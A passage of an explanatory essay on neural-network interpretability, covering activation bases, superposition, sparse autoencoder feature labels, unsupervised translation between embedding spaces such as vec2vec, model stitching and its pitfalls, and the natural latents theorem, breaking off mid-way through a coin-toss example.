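# Translating between neural networks and explaining them in human terms

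## Representations, coordinates and the difference between translating and interpreting

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. Anyone who has the network can read these numbers, but working out what they represent is much harder, and is the aim of the field of interpretability. Researchers have also found ways to convert one network's internal numbers into another's, in some cases without any examples of which states correspond. A person can make such a conversion accurately without knowing what either set of numbers represents.

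### Activations and their coordinates

An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Pythia-70M, a small language model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), carries 512 numbers from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Such a list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A representation is the way a network encodes inputs as activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to every input x.

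Writing an activation vector as numbers requires a basis, a set of axes along which the vector is split into components. For example, the two-dimensional vector (3, 4) extends three units along the first axis and four along the second. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6), the components of the same vector become 5 and 0. The vector itself has not changed, and its length is still 5. But if the direction (0.6, 0.8) represented "this text is in French", the new components would show only that feature, whereas the old ones would show two moderate signals with no obvious meaning.

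A network's behaviour often doesn't determine which axes to use for its activations. If we multiply every activation at some layer by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights applied to those activations by the inverse of M, the network's internal numbers change but its outputs stay the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents individual words. There is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate of a word embedding to mean anything in particular.

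### Privileged bases, and neurons with several meanings

Some parts of a network single out certain axes. Many layers apply an activation function, a rule that acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). On axes turned clockwise by 45 degrees, the same vector has components 1.41 and 0, which ReLU would not change. The result therefore depends on which axes are used. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special in this way, and they reserve the word "neuron" for a direction in a privileged basis. In such a basis, there is some reason to expect features, the directions or components that researchers propose as units of meaning, to line up with neurons, though they need not.

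A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, contains both kinds of place. Its neurons are in blocks called MLPs, which apply an activation function. The residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its output, has no activation function, so it should have no privileged basis.

An axis of a transformer's residual stream can stand out statistically for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large models reach values up to twenty times those of any other coordinate. To find out why, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, but dropped to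 almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes. Yet the model did not depend on its original axes. When they replaced a normalisation step that depends slightly on the coordinates and rotated the whole residual stream, performance barely changed. They mainly suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time, but they did not prove that it was the cause.

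Single neurons are often hard to interpret, even where the architecture favours them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a classic vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since each active feature looks like a faint trace of several others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

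Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in toy networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They left open how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

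### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If superposition is right, there are more meaningful directions than neurons. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b), and a decoder takes the weighted sum of the dictionary directions, x̂ = Mᵀc. Training adjusts M and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most coefficients to zero by penalising their sum, and the constant α sets the trade-off between the two. Each row of M is then one feature. Anthropic reports that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to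 split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

That formula doesn't include what a feature means. Another language model usually writes the labels afterwards. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and, for each feature, collected 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it. They gave these to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked, to write a short description of the feature. A scoring model then received the description along with other passages, and had to predict which of them would activate the feature.

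The results vary a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activation. Among the first five features of one dictionary, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature that GPT-4 described as the number 5 plus, more weakly, some names and nouns. The plausible label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a feature's description as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. Better evidence comes from testing near misses, inputs that resemble the labelled property without having it.

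Bases other than SAEs are also worth trying. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many components it takes to account for subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had measured MLP blocks at their output, after a further matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora, Wu and colleagues measured the neurons before that mixing, in the privileged basis, and used a better estimate of each neuron's influence. They found that about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which is about as compact as the account using SAE features. This weakens the old case against neurons, but it doesn't show that people can name what each neuron represents. A human-interpretable basis is one whose components each match something a person can name or recognise.

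### What would count as success

A translation is a map T that turns network A's activation for an input into the activation network B would have for the same input. It succeeds if T(f_A(x)) is close to f_B(x), including for inputs that weren't used to find T. One can measure this distance directly or use model stitching, a test that Huh and colleagues describe. The experimenter runs an input through the early layers of A, applies T, feeds the result into the later layers of B, and checks whether the combined network still performs its task. Some methods, such as vec2vec for text embeddings, find T without matched pairs of activations, but the standard of success is the same. T could pass every such test even if nobody could name anything that either network represents.

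An interpretation is a falsifiable statement, in human terms, of what an activation or part of it stands for. It succeeds if a person can use it to predict what the activation responds to and what changing the activation does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for each kind of prediction. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years between 2000 and 2003". The observational test checks that the neuron activates on "2001" and not on "pizza". In the intervention test, the network completes "The year after Y is". The experimenters replace the neuron's value with the one it takes for another year and check whether the answer changes to match.

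They applied both tests to GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from the small fraction whose labels GPT-4's own scoring had rated highest. On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the test strings that fitted its label, and the label covered only half of the strings on which the neuron activated. In the intervention test, they found no evidence that the network used the neurons to represent the labelled concepts.

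SAE features sometimes pass both halves of the test. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of the letter "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect from a feature that helps to produce "let's" and possessives. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned this feature up in *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's advice on how to spend $10 was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

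A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examine a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of the passages that activated it most strongly. Turning the feature up removed the disclaimers, although the label suggests it would produce more. They appeared in 87.5 per cent of the unmodified model's answers to questions about its identity and in none at the strongest setting. At an intermediate setting, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimers, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Turning down a comparable feature in Gemma-2-2B-it produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we".

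An explanation can pass the intervention test and still be wrong about how the model ordinarily works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer as predicted, but through a route that the unedited model did not use.

### An early proposal, and three questions

Around autumn 2022, Maxwell Clarke posted *My tentative interpretability research agenda* on the forum LessWrong. It proposed finding translations between the representations of two networks "without necessarily discovering a translation into our representations". The plan grew out of Clarke's comment on another post, *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, about what structure inside a network survives every smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Part of the answer was topology, the properties of a shape that stretching and bending don't change.

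Clarke wanted to use topology as an anchor. One would train two autoencoders, networks that squeeze data through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The activations in the narrow layer form a cloud of points, denser in some regions than in others. Contours drawn at higher and higher densities split the cloud into islands, then into smaller islands, forming a tree. If both networks' trees have the same distinctive branches, one can match the branches and derive a transformation between the two spaces without a privileged basis. Clarke was unsure that this would work, mainly because the training would have to leave the topology free but still readable afterwards. Clarke also thought one could build a transformation from these spaces into something meaningful to people, but gave no method for that step. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a post from a 2022 research sprint, was more hopeful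 about this step and proposed identifying simple concepts in simple models and using them to reach complex concepts in larger ones.

Two networks must have something in common for translation between them to work. The most ambitious account of what they share is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which Huh and colleagues conjecture that neural networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and texts are partial records of the same world, and networks move closer to a common representation of it as they grow and train on more varied data and tasks. Huh and colleagues compare networks by which inputs each one places near one another, and rotating the axes does not change that. The hypothesis could therefore be true without determining which basis a network uses.

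How much translating between networks can help us interpret them depends on three questions that researchers dispute. The first is whether different networks share the full arrangement of their inputs or only its rough outline. The second is whether the shared structure comes with a basis, so that comparing networks would pick out particular components, or fits any choice of axes equally well. The third is whether the components of that basis, if there is one, match concepts people understand. Elhage and colleagues had a reason to doubt that they must, and declined to define a feature as something people understand, because a network like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might find an important chemical structure that no chemist would at first recognise.

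## How one network's representation is translated into another's

### Fitting a map to matched inputs

The simplest way to find a translation is to run the same inputs through both networks and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Network A's activations form a matrix X, with one row per input, and network B's form a matrix Y, with rows in the same order. Least squares finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of the squared differences between the translated activations and B's actual activations. With enough varied inputs, the solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. The two networks' activations can differ in length because W needn't be square.

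A general matrix can stretch some directions and flatten others, so it may fit well even if the two networks arrange their inputs rather differently. Orthogonal Procrustes minimises ‖XR − Y‖² but allows only rotations and reflections, the matrices R for which RᵀR is the identity, which preserve all lengths and angles. When we expand the square, the only term that depends on R is −2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), so the best R maximises this trace. We take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Dropping the stretch gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. If B's activations were A's turned by 90 degrees and doubled in length, least squares would recover both the turn and the doubling, while Procrustes would recover only the turn.

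Researchers first used such maps on word embeddings. As Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec*, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed in 2013 that the word embeddings of different languages have similar geometries, and aligned them with a linear map fitted to a small dictionary. Later work translated words, and then sentences, using a rotation found without any translated pairs, according to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). Researchers still use Procrustes to compare whole models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits one rotation on a subset of words and uses it to transfer a "J-lens", which relates a model's intermediate states to its output, into another model's space.

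In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found a way to compare networks without fitting a map at all. Their relative representations, which Dar also describes, locate each input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs a₁, …, aₖ:

r(x) = [cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₖ))]

Rotating all of a network's activations leaves these cosines unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation give the same list for the same input. The method still needs some matched data, because both networks must process the same anchors. It also changes the format of the activations, so the later layers of an ordinary network can't take them as input. In 2023 Valentino Maiorca and colleagues went back to estimating a direct map between the two spaces, so that one network's encoder could feed another's decoder (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026, *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical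 Geodesic Matching*).

### Finding a map without matched inputs

If the two networks have processed different inputs, there are no pairs to fit, only two clouds of points. Translation is still possible if the clouds have similar shapes that are irregular enough. Suppose texts about cooking form a dense clump in both spaces, close to a looser clump about nutrition and far from one about football. We could then line up the clumps without knowing what any of them was about. This would not work with two perfectly round clouds, because they would fit together equally well in every orientation.

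Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, the first method to translate text embeddings in this way. A text embedding is a single vector that a model produces for a whole passage, usually so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. vec2vec needs a collection of embeddings from each of two models, but no pairs and no access to the model that produced the source embeddings. (This makes it a security problem, because someone who steals a database of embeddings can use it to extract information about the original documents.)

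vec2vec consists of five small networks. The input adapters In₁ and In₂ carry an embedding from model 1 or model 2 into a shared space. A backbone S, which both models have in common, processes it there, and the output adapters Out₁ and Out₂ turn the result into an embedding for model 1 or model 2. These parts combine into two kinds of route:

- F₁(x) = Out₂(S(In₁(x))) translates from model 1 to model 2, and F₂(y) = Out₁(S(In₂(y))) translates back.
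- R₁(x) = Out₁(S(In₁(x))) returns an embedding to the space it came from, and R₂ does the same for model 2.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The first is an adversarial loss, in which a discriminator network learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Each model's space has one discriminator, and the shared space has two. This loss rules out translations that land where the target model never puts any text, but it does not ensure that each text lands in the right place. A translator could swap the embeddings of texts about cooking with those of texts about football, and if the two clusters had about the same size and shape, the overall distribution would still look correct.

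The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(x) − x‖² plus the same term for model 2, penalizes changes to an embedding when it is mapped into the shared space and back. This rules out a shared space in which the differences between texts disappear. The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² plus its counterpart, penalizes changes to an embedding when it is translated into the other model's space and back. This rules out translations that merge different texts, since the reverse translation could not separate them. But a translator that mapped texts about cooking to embeddings for football, and vice versa, would still have a low cycle-consistency loss if it reversed the swap on the way back.

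The fourth loss, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, penalizes translation for changing the inner product of two texts' embeddings, a measure of their similarity. Exchanging cooking and football would increase this loss, because it would put football next to nutrition. Any rotation of the whole cloud of embeddings would preserve the inner products, but most rotations would put embeddings where the target model has none, which the adversarial loss penalizes. Together, the two losses allow only rotations that map the cloud almost exactly onto itself.

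The method depends on this combination. In one test, translating from the embedding model GTE to another, GTR, the full method picked out the correct target for 91 per cent of texts. The figure fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the pairwise loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space, or when they skipped tuning the training settings.

### How well vec2vec works

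Jha and colleagues trained each translator on embeddings of two million passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. One model embedded one million of the passages and the other model embedded the rest. Because adversarial training is unstable, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They then translated embeddings of new passages in batches of 8,192 and counted how often a translation was closer to the correct target embedding than to any of the other 8,191. This top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 for the 20 translation directions among five text models.

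Some of these translations were easier than others. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on the same older network, BERT, and their embeddings are compatible enough that one can usually find the match without translating. GTR and Granite are built on other networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy for five of the directions, with and without translation, on Natural Questions and on a set of 8,192 medical records.

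| Direction | Same base network? | Familiar text, untranslated | Familiar text, vec2vec | Medical records, untranslated | Medical records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | No | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Stella to GTR | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GTR to E5 | No | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GTE to E5 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| GTE to Stella | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

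Vec2vec's results are impressive for models with different base networks, whose untranslated embeddings match no better than chance. On familiar text, it matches nearly all of these embeddings correctly. On medical records, its accuracy for these pairs of models ranges from 0.01 to 0.60. Even the worst of these results is better than guessing, since the correct record ranks about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for a random ordering. The only perfect scores on medical records (1.00) are between GTE and Stella, whose embeddings can be matched without translation.

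Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence for a "strong" version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that text models trained with the same objective converge on a common space, and that one can learn to translate through that space without paired examples. The results on medical records fit this claim poorly, because a translation based on a common space should also work for unfamiliar text. However, the models may have more in common than vec2vec used. From GTE to E5, 98 per cent of the medical records matched before translation and only 54 per cent afterwards, so at least some of the errors came from the translator.

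Training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained translators between two related models and between two unrelated ones, using 15 random starting points for each pair and a fixed limit on training time. Accuracy reached 80 per cent in 14 of the runs for the related pair, but in only three for the unrelated pair. Translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was even harder, with accuracies between 0 and 72 per cent.

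Average closeness to the target is a poor measure of a translation's success. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vec2vec's translations from Granite to GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the correct targets. Optimal transport, an older matching technique that Jha and colleagues used as a baseline, reached 0.85 but found almost none of the correct matches, whereas vec2vec found 95 per cent. A likely reason is that a model's embeddings have much in common. Dar reports that their mean accounts for about 30 to 70 per cent of each vector's length, so a translation can come close to the target without capturing what is distinctive about the text.

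### A simpler method

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with a few standard steps and finds a linear translation. It first subtracts the mean from each set of embeddings and scales every vector to length 1.

1. Sort the embeddings in each space into 20 clusters and find the centre of each. Compute how similar the centres are to one another within each space.
2. Find the pairing of the two sets of centres under which these similarities agree best. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is hard for large sets but takes seconds for 20 centres. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times, since any single attempt may go wrong.
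3. Use the paired centres as anchors for relative representations. Pair each embedding in the first space with the average of the 50 embeddings in the second that have the most similar relative representations.
4. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs with Procrustes.
5. Translate the embeddings with this rotation, pair them with their new nearest neighbours, fit again, and average the new matrix with the old. Repeat this many times, then make one last correction based on 500 clusters.

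On text from Natural Questions, mini-vec2vec's top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for the same 20 directions. It used 60,000 passages, including those set aside for testing. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. The results hardly varied between runs, but GTE and GTR needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then accuracy was occasionally around 0.90.

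mini-vec2vec also shows that, for familiar text, these models' embeddings are nearly rotations of one another. vec2vec's success did not establish this, because its networks could have learned a complicated, nonlinear translation.

### Internal activations

Both methods translate finished embeddings of whole passages. Developers train embedding models to put similar texts close together, so it isn't surprising that the models' outputs have similar geometries. Interpretability research mostly studies the activations inside a network, which no one has trained to be comparable in this way.

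Narayanaswamy and colleagues have since aligned internal activations in small image classifiers without matched examples. Their method scales the activations to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and looks for the rotation that brings the first network's points as close as possible to points of the second. The score for a rotation R is the average of exp(−d²/2σ²) over all pairs of points from the two networks, where d is the distance between them along the sphere. The search starts with a large σ, so that distant pairs also affect the score, and reduces it in stages until only close pairs do. It therefore aligns the clouds as a whole first, then the clusters, then single points. This resembles Clarke's 2022 proposal to match islands of density and then the smaller islands within them.

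They tested the rotations by model stitching, joining the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another. The stitched networks were about as accurate as ones that used a Procrustes rotation fitted to 1,024 matched examples: 96.6 per cent against 96.8 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 72.8 against 73.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 31.2 and 34.5.

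The search often settled on a wrong alignment, so they ran it 50 times for each dataset and kept the rotation with the highest score. On CIFAR-10, high scores went with high accuracy when σ was small, so this selection needs no matched examples. But small changes to the settings could have large, unexplained effects, and the more complex spaces they tried, including CLIP's, often still needed some anchors. The two classifiers in each pair had the same design and learned from the same dataset, which is a much easier case than two large language models from different developers.

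### When a close match is not usable

Even a translation that closely matches its target may be useless to the receiving network. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a middle layer of Pythia-160M to a middle layer of the larger Pythia-410M. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the larger model's real activations. They then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

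On its own, the larger model answered 8.8 per cent of the questions correctly. When translated activations replaced its own, it answered 0.3 per cent correctly. This was partly because the map had learned to match directions but not lengths, and produced vectors about 80 times too short. Correcting the lengths raised the figure only to 0.8 per cent, and translations taken from the wrong questions did about as badly. Putting the model's own activations back in by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the drop. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the larger model answered so few questions correctly on its own that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from translation. But it shows that a translation can reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 and still leave out what the receiving network needs.

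### When stitched networks use different information

Model stitching avoids this problem by testing whether the receiving network can use the translation. The experimenter keeps networks A and B fixed and trains only the simple layer that joins them. The two main training methods are direct matching and task training. Direct matching makes the layer's output as similar as possible to B's own activation for the same input. Task training makes the combined network give the correct answer, and the layer can output any activation that leads B's later layers to that answer.

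*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the error of a stitched network from how closely the two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. Networks with similar geometries should therefore be easy to stitch together. This doesn't imply that easily stitched networks have similar geometries, though researchers have often concluded from a successful stitch that the two networks capture similar information.

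Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can pass the stitching test while using entirely different information. They gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour, so a network could classify the images by either shape or colour. One network had been trained to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it relied on shape. Another had been trained to name the background colour and ignore the digit. They then used task training to stitch the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later layers. The combined network did better than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

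Some information about shape might have passed through the colour network unused. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour to one trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network classified every patch correctly, although none contained a digit. They then replaced the first network with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce thousands of variations on each. A stitching layer could also connect these to the digit network and to the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In another test, they joined a network trained on photographs to the last layer of one trained to recognise birdsong. The combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88 per cent accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78 per cent on birdsong.

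Their explanation is that stitching mainly requires well-separated clusters. If A's activations form ten clusters, a simple layer can send each one to a region that B's later layers assign to the right class, regardless of how the clusters relate to each other. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. The test still provides some information, since some stitches failed. For example, the random vectors did not work in the early layers of the ImageNet network. But a failure is hard to interpret, because it may only mean that training didn't find a good stitching layer.

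This objection applies to the usual practice of stitching classifiers together and treating the resulting accuracy as a measure of what they have in common. It does not apply in the same way to vec2vec, which trains without labels that would tell it where to send each cluster. Vec2vec also has to find one passage among 8,192, which requires much more than sorting inputs into ten groups.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version of the test. They found that direct matching could also be misleading, because it gave high similarity in the deeper layers between a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and one trained on copies in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. For each photograph, they therefore adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activation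 in the first network as the photograph does. If the second network relies on the same cues, it should also respond similarly to both inputs. They train the stitching layer on the artificial inputs, with the second network's own response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs. With this method, the similarity between the two networks fell to chance, as it should if they use different cues. So far this has worked only for image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of similarity to check it against.

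### Matching only what affects behaviour

A network's activations also contain information that doesn't affect its output. A stitching layer can use this information. Because the layer replaces B's whole activation, it also needs to produce only one adequate activation for each answer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tries to match only the parts that affect behaviour in both networks.

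Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, with an overall scaling factor. The rotations should gather the relevant information into the first k coordinates and leave everything else in the rest. MAS then exchanges only those k coordinates. If h_A and h_B are the two networks' activations, B's new activation is

h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹[(1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. (The formula is for networks of equal width.) After the exchange, B should go on as A would have done. Training requires this to work from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs to the same network. The exchanges within a network encourage the rotations to keep irrelevant information out of the first k coordinates.

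Grant compared MAS with stitching on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks had learned to count up to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. MAS needed about four dimensions to transfer this behaviour from one network to another. Stitching transferred it almost perfectly with two, fewer than the networks seem to use, which suggests it relied on a shortcut.

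MAS can also reveal differences that geometric comparisons miss. Transformers trained on the counting task recompute the count at each step, whereas the recurrent networks keep a running total. As one would expect, exchanges between the two kinds of network worked badly, but two standard measures based on the similarities between inputs gave values that Grant considers too high. Grant also fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or harmless. Exchanges between two toxic copies worked better than those between a toxic and a harmless one. MAS does not guarantee that exchanges exclude all irrelevant information, and most of the evidence for it comes from simple counting tasks.

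MAS can be narrowed further, to a single variable such as the number of items counted so far. Grant found that networks trained to repeat a count, to round it to a multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four each had a part that represented number, but they represented it differently. To find these parts, Grant had to specify in advance what each network should do if the number were different. Grant therefore supplied the concept of number, and MAS tested whether one network's representation of it could replace another's.

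## The view that structure shared by networks leads to human concepts

Some researchers expect that we won't always have to supply a concept in advance, as Grant did with number, because many concepts come from the world. If different networks learn the same structure because it exists in the world, people should have learned it too, since they learn from the same world. A translation between two networks would then be a step towards a translation into human concepts.

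### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed a general version of this argument called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Science relies on the fact that most of the detail in one part of the world doesn't affect what happens far away, and that a few numbers can usually summarise the detail that does. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones.

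The standard example is a gas. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of this research, describes molecules bouncing around in a box. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer soon loses track of individual molecules. After that, the best predictions anyone can make depend only on the total energy (or, equivalently, the temperature), the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligent or alien observer would face the same limit, because it comes from the gas rather than from the observer, and so would also have a use for the concept of temperature.

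Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to signs that minds converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks seem to contain many representations that people can interpret, and developers have merged separate networks into one. But these signs could also arise because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Minds with different brains or training data might still divide up the world differently.

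Another problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that two models can in principle make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for further conditions under which the variables inside one model must correspond to those inside another. The 2024 forum post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains why this correspondence matters for interpretability. Researchers often try to reduce a network to a simpler circuit that does the same thing, but it is harder and more valuable to match parts of the network to things in the world that people also represent.

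### The translation theorem

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a probabilistic model that explains the observations by means of hidden variables, or latents: Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The two models give every possible observation the same probability, but their latents may be completely different. Alice and Bob may also disagree about the rest of the world. The theorem uses two conditions that a latent Λ can satisfy:

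- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once we know Λ, they are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to determine Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, since we can read the colour from any one of them. But the colour doesn't mediate between the patches if they also share something else, such as the lighting. The temperature of a gas satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the exact state of one chunk doesn't help us predict the state of a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

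Their main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. In the exact case, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′ because Λ′ is redundant. They are also independent once we know Λ, because Λ mediates. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary, so only one value of Λ′ is possible once we know Λ.

Suppose that Alice has a natural latent and that Bob's latent mediates. By the theorem, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out Alice's. The reverse need not be true, because Bob's latent may contain other information. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other. They then contain the same information, though perhaps in different forms, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

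Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that among latents that mediate, only natural ones come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

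Neither condition usually holds exactly, so the theorem includes error terms, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains, on average, for someone who has seen only one of the two parts. The uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is then limited:

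H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

### A coin tossed 1,000 times

Suppose a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p is tossed 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 tosses and X₂ the second 500. The tosses are independent given p, so the bias p mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂. The bias is also roughly redundant, because each half gives an estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is about 0.02 unless the coin is very lopsided. If the first half contains 300 heads, its estimate is 0.60, and the second half will probably give an estimate within a few hundredths of that.

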